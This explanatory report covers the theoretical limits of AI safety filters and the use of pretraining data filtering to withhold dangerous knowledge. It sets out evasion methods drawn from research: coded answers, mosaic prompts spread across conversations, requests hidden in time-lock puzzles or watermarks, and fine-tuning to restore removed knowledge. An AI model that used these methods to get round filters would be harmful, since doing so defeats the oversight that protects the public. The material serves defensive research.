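In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four in the July draft, and with the Forum's backing they could be used more widely than a single developer's scale.

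## What filters provably cannot do, and leaving the knowledge out

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognize one framing. Two theoretical papers prove that, under certain assumptions, no filter can recognize every disguise. Real systems do not meet all of those assumptions, so the proofs do not rule out filters that work well in practice. A developer can also avoid having to recognize disguises by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned, even in code.

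### When any answer could be a code

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a filter that reads only the model's answer. They assumed that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and they counted a coded answer as harmful if the user can decode it into a harmful one.

Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and only D is harmful. The user describes a code that swaps A and D, so the model writes A in place of D. A filter without the code cannot distinguish an A that stands for D from an ordinary A. Other codes swap D with B or C, so the filter is guaranteed to stop D only if it blocks all four answers. The proof extends this reasoning to every text up to a given length and shows that such a filter must allow all of them or none.

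The code in this example would be useless to an attacker, because anyone who can put D in a codebook already has D. To learn something new, the user needs a general rule that works on text they have not seen. Many such rules produce strange-looking text, which a filter can block if the developer is willing to lose harmless coded answers too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they apply complicated rules, although tools that run computer code can make them more reliable.

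Their other argument concerns prompts and answers that contain programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. For example, a program might run a long calculation and do harm only if the calculation ends, and no general method can determine in advance whether it will. A filter therefore cannot always work out what a set of instructions will produce without running them. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A filter can also block any program it cannot analyse, though this causes more false alarms.

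### Harmful wholes from harmless answers

Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something harmful. Ransomware, for instance, consists largely of functions that also have ordinary uses. Even a filter that judged every conversation correctly would let the pieces through.

In principle, a user can get any text past a filter that permits at least two different answers, because each choice between two answers carries one bit of information and enough bits can encode any text. At one bit per conversation and eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations, which a provider would probably notice.

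The more practical version requires the user to know which pieces to request and how to combine them. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a model that can write the letters of the alphabet gives no new information to someone who already knows how to arrange them into a dangerous text. Mosaic prompts should therefore help people who have a plan but lack the time or skill to make the parts. A novice might also ask the model for the plan, but a filter is more likely to recognize that request.

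Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic's 30-day data retention for Fable 5 moves partway towards this approach.

### Hiding a request behind a long computation

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In a standard version, the solver has to find

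$$
r^{(2^t)} \bmod n ,
$$

the remainder when $r^{(2^t)}$ is divided by $n$. The number $n$ is the product of two primes that only the puzzle's author knows. Cryptographers believe that anyone else has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in all, and that using more computers does not speed this up.

If $r=2$, $n=35$ and $t=10$, a solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time, and gets 16. The author knows that 35 is 5 × 7, and can therefore replace the exponent $2^{10}=1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24. That remainder is also 16, and computing $2^{16}$ takes only four squarings. With numbers of realistic size, a solver might need a billion squarings and the author a few thousand.

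In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter must decide much sooner, when it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them. The hidden request survives if the attacker can embed it like a watermark that withstands the permitted edits. This result is relevant to the guardrail that rewrites prompts in plain English, but a complete rewrite may destroy any watermark that researchers currently know how to make.

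Ball and colleagues' result for answers also covers filters that read the prompt, even filters with more computing power than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognize, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. For the proof, they construct a model and a standard of harm under which judging an answer requires solving a puzzle that no practical filter could solve.

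### How far the proofs reach

The table compares what the four main results assume.

| Result | What the filter reads | Filter's computing power | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing result for coded answers | The answer | Unlimited | The model can apply any code, and the user may know how to undo it |
| Mosaic prompts | One conversation at a time | Unlimited | The user knows how the pieces fit together |
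| Time-lock result for prompts | The prompt | Much less than the model's | The model can find and solve the hidden puzzle |
| Time-lock result for answers | The prompt and the answer | Can exceed the model's | No practical filter can recognize the harm |

An exchange classifier takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so it usually has access to the definition of a code. Glukhov and colleagues say their all-or-nothing result does not cover such filters. But if the model learned the code elsewhere, as in the fine-tuning attacks that Youstra and colleagues studied, the conversation would not contain the definition and the difficulty could return.

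The time-lock result for prompts assumes that the filter uses much less computation than the model, which is realistic because developers want such filters. Its model is less realistic because Ball and colleagues build it to look for hidden puzzles. An ordinary model would need instructions for finding and solving the puzzle, and a filter could look for those instructions. Ball and colleagues call their model contrived but note that attackers have exploited flaws that once seemed equally artificial, including one that led to the theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Their proof rules out a filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but it does not estimate how often attacks on an actual model would succeed.

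The result for answers applies to exchange classifiers, but it doesn't fit the case of a novice who needs long, reliable instructions for a weapon very well. A classifier can probably understand any text that a beginner can follow. The user could decode a disguised answer with software, but the model would still have to write in the disguise, which can make its answers much less accurate. The result is more worrying for computer code, where even experts can miss a deliberate flaw.

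Neither paper's proofs cover activation probes in general. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model, and Glukhov and colleagues exclude methods that use the model's internal representations. If a model solves a puzzle internally, a probe could read the result from its activations without repeating the computation. Optimized attacks like those by Bailey and colleagues might still fool the probe.

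### Filtering the training data

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from the training data does not need to recognize disguised requests for it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents related to biological threats in two stages:

1. Software searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the data.
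2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. When the models could not compare answers side by side, those trained on filtered data scored at about chance. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

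They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also failed to teach the filtered models the missing material, though it did undo circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

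The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when given the abstracts. A user who finds a dangerous document could therefore supply the missing knowledge, and a model with a search tool could look it up. Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using such documents, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

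For a chat service, the risk that users will supply the missing information is probably more important than the risk that they will retrain the model, because most users cannot retrain it. But supplying the information puts the dangerous material into the conversation, where a classifier can read it. Rathi and Radford (2026) add in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a classifier more evidence. Filtering the training data and checking conversations could therefore reinforce each other.

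O'Brien and colleagues did not test coded requests, but leaving knowledge out of a model should protect against them too, because a code that hides a question from a safeguard still cannot supply facts the model lacks. This approach is unlikely to prevent behaviour such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests, which requires little specialized knowledge. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack.

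### Evidence from larger models

Two studies from 2026 found that filtering became more effective as models grew, at least up to five billion parameters. If it had become less effective, results from small models would be little help to leading developers.

Rathi and Radford used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from the training data. They filtered individual tokens, which can remove a medical passage from an otherwise unrelated document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

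In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else.

Results from AI companies are less encouraging. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Filtering removed a third of the model's already small lead over guessing.

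OpenAI used less biology-related data in training its GPT-OSS models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the models still did about as well on biology as one would expect from a comparison with o4-mini, which did not have the same reduction. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works may depend on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might also learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses.

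Some developers do not yet filter for specific dangers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, and this may cost very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Retraining the largest of these models, which has three billion parameters, restored the lost performance for about $80.

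The data may be harder to obtain than the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues report that the questions and biology texts they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and those texts were chosen to be fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material would take more expertise.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made it harder to restore removed knowledge by retraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. Without these extra steps, a filtered model with about one billion parameters needed only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With them, it needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

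These token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for models with public parameters and will not keep working as models become more capable.

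### Why filtering cannot remove dual-use skills

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on specialized facts that honest users rarely need. It works less well for hacking, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary code, bug reports and documentation. A filter that removed all of this material would also remove the model's ability to program. If it removed only texts about hacking, a capable model could still use its general knowledge of software to find flaws.

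Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language, and measured how well the model predicted similar text. Their experiment does not show that filtering can separate attack from defence. A model can be bad at predicting security papers and still be good at finding flaws in a program.

They also propose a way to keep dual-use knowledge for users who need it. Their method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and trains it on that subject's data. The developer can switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. Switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its data out of training. A vaccine researcher could use virology knowledge that the public version lacks. But most customers would need the programming module, so the developer would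 still have to decide which of them to trust.
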